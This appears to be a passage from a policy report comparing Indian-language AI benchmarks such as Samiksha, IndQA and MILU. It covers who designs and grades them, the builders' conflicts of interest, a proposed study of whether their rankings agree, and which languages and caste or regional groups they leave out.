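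Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked at what developers report. Both work at the government authority that runs India's national identity system. They found that Sarvam AI tested its largest model on IndiVibe, Krutrim tested Krutrim-2 on BharatBench, and BharatGen tested Param-2 on a group of tests that includes neither. They gave Indian-language testing 2 out of 6 points for maturity, with none for a shared standard and none for independent checking. Ten of the 12 supported groups had published no standard scores in the areas the survey covered.

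BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, is one of the 12. It builds the Param models, and researchers connected with it also build tests. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains questions in languages with little digital text (11 languages, by Agarwal and Jain's count). It labels each question as testing either knowledge or language, so a developer can tell whether a model doesn't know a fact or doesn't understand the grammar. Agarwal and Jain warn against treating IndicParam as fully independent, because some of its authors are affiliated with BharatGen and the models tested on it include BharatGen's Param-2.

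The government's Bhashini programme, launched in 2022, focuses on translation and speech. The state decides which languages to support and pays for the work. The public can donate recordings and translations, while research groups collect and check data and build the models. Like Te Hiku's recordings, this data can help a model understand people, but it does not record which answers they prefer.

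AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, has contributed to Bhashini and publishes its own tests, including MILU, a multiple-choice test that draws on regional and state exams. *MILU* (2025) evaluated more than 42 models, and the best, GPT-4o, answered 74% correctly. Models did worse on arts, humanities, law and governance than on science. Models adapted to Indian languages scored only slightly better than guessing, so training on a language does not by itself teach a model about the place where people speak it. The scores are old, but MILU is still one of the few tests that more than one Indian developer reports.

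In August 2026 AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched a broader platform called Voice of India. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), it covers speech, language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and legal reasoning. The founders hope governments and companies will consult it before choosing a system. If they do, the researchers who write its cultural questions will have some influence over what officials buy.

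The table compares one test from each kind of builder on the five decisions from the start of the report. MILU represents the research groups in public institutions.

| Decision | Samiksha | IndQA | MILU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Paid workers, within themes from civil society organisations | Experts, followed by OpenAI's filter | Researchers, partly from existing exams |
| Who supplies the candidate answers | The tested models | The tested models, with an expert's ideal answer for reference | The writers of the multiple-choice options |
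| Who annotates | Researchers write the standard; native speakers and model judges apply it | Experts write the standard; a model applies it | Question-writers set the key; a program can apply it |
| How disagreement is combined | An average of scores | Revision until reviewers approve | One correct answer |
| Who controls the finished data | The three partners | OpenAI | The researchers, who published it for anyone to use |

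India's arrangement protects tests from political steering better than China's, because no official has to approve the answers. But it also lets each developer report only the tests that suit it. Agarwal and Jain argue that the government should consider whether publicly funded developers disclose their results. The government could require them to publish scores on several outside tests without writing any of the questions itself.

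### Whether the tests rank models alike

No study appears to have compared the rankings from Samiksha, IndQA and the publicly funded tests. The published results can't show whether the rankings agree because they cover different models. Only GPT-5 appears in both the IndQA and Samiksha results. It came first on IndQA, but its place on Samiksha ranged from first to last, depending on who graded it and how.

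GPT-5's Hindi rankings also give reason for doubt. It scores 91 and is among the top five models in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* ranking, which is based on reasoning tests. Samiksha's human graders put it eighth in Hindi. The rankings cover different models and measure different skills, so both could be right.

The grading method alone can also change how models rank. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports on 3,471 factual questions about India, each in 20 languages. The researchers graded six models' answers in two ways, with a model judge and by checking for matching words, and Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini swapped places when the method changed. These questions had reference answers, and graders have even more room to differ on questions without a single right answer.

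A proper comparison would use about 15 current models from Indian, American and Chinese developers, all run with the same settings. Each model would answer a sample of questions from Samiksha, from IndQA and from at least one publicly funded test. IndQA and Samiksha share ten languages, so researchers could compare rankings within each language and avoid confusing differences between languages with differences between tests.

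The researchers would then need to swap the graders. Samiksha's workers would grade answers to IndQA's questions, and experts would write rubrics for some of Samiksha's. If the rankings changed with the questions but not the graders, the tests would be measuring different knowledge. If they changed with the graders, workers and experts would have different standards. The researchers should also split each test in half and compare the rankings from the two halves. If the rankings from Samiksha's halves had a Kendall's tau of only 0.6, a tau of 0.5 between Samiksha and IndQA would be close to the best anyone could expect.

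To account for OpenAI's filter, the study would need some of the questions OpenAI discarded, which only OpenAI can provide. Much of the software for the rest of the study may already exist. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents an open framework that runs tests of reasoning, safety, social bias and Indian cultural knowledge on the same models. Its builders tried it on five fairly small models, which did well on several safety tasks but worse on culture and on bias specific to India.

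### What each builder stands to gain

Microsoft helped design Samiksha, ran its model judges and supplied several of its authors. It also makes Phi-4, one of the models tested, and owns a large share of OpenAI. The human results do not suggest favouritism, since GPT-5 came last on single answers and the researchers highlighted that finding. Still, Microsoft sells AI services in India and helped decide what counts as a good answer there, so an outside team should repeat the analysis.

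Karya has a commercial relationship with Microsoft. Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* describes how Microsoft hired it to collect conversations from more than 2,000 villagers, and how it carried out a large evaluation for Microsoft Research. Karya sells human evaluation, so it benefits if model judges turn out to be unreliable. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) announced in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that it would launch Samiksha alongside tests it had developed with Anthropic. Samiksha included none of Anthropic's models, but CIP has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

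OpenAI has the most direct interest, because it sells the product that IndQA measures. It gains publicity and learns which subjects need work even when its models score poorly. But the filter counts against its models, so a simple charge of self-promotion is less convincing.

Publicly funded researchers have products too. BharatGen needs its Param models to do well so that it can justify its public funding. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) reports that AI4Bharat helped release models for speech, translation and document reading, weeks after it launched a platform that evaluates speech and document systems. IBM also has a stake in MILU, a test that its *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* presents as the work of its Indian research lab.

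### Who is missing

Bhat and colleagues do not report the caste, religion, age or home state of Samiksha's workers. Karya focuses on rural and marginalised communities, which is better than recruiting on an English-language website, but readers cannot check who took part. The 15 people who wrote questions for the pilot were all aged between 19 and 36, and 14 had studied at university. Nobody can weight the results afterwards unless the builders recorded such details about participants.

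Caste could affect both the questions and the grades. Suppose a Dalit student, from a group that other castes once treated as untouchable, asks what to do when classmates refuse to eat with her. A grader who has never faced this might accept advice to talk it over. Another might mark the answer down for leaving out the law against caste abuse or the risk of retaliation. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. OpenAI's experts include a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equality, but OpenAI introduces its experts by profession and gives no figures for caste or religion.

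Samiksha and IndQA each cover ten of India's 22 official languages. Samiksha includes Assamese and IndQA includes Odia, but both leave out Kashmiri, Santali (the language of one of the country's largest indigenous groups), and Urdu, which has about 50 million speakers in India, most of them Muslim. IndicParam tests some smaller languages, but its exam-style questions measure whether a model knows facts in a language, not whether speakers of that language would find the model's advice useful.

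A benchmark can underrepresent a region even when someone from that region takes part. At Samiksha's education workshop, a representative from Nagaland, a small state in the northeast, objected that models kept recommending courses in digital skills and AI. Many young people there want to move to bigger cities and train for beauty and spa work. The workshop ran mainly in English, and neither Samiksha nor IndQA has any questions in a Naga language.
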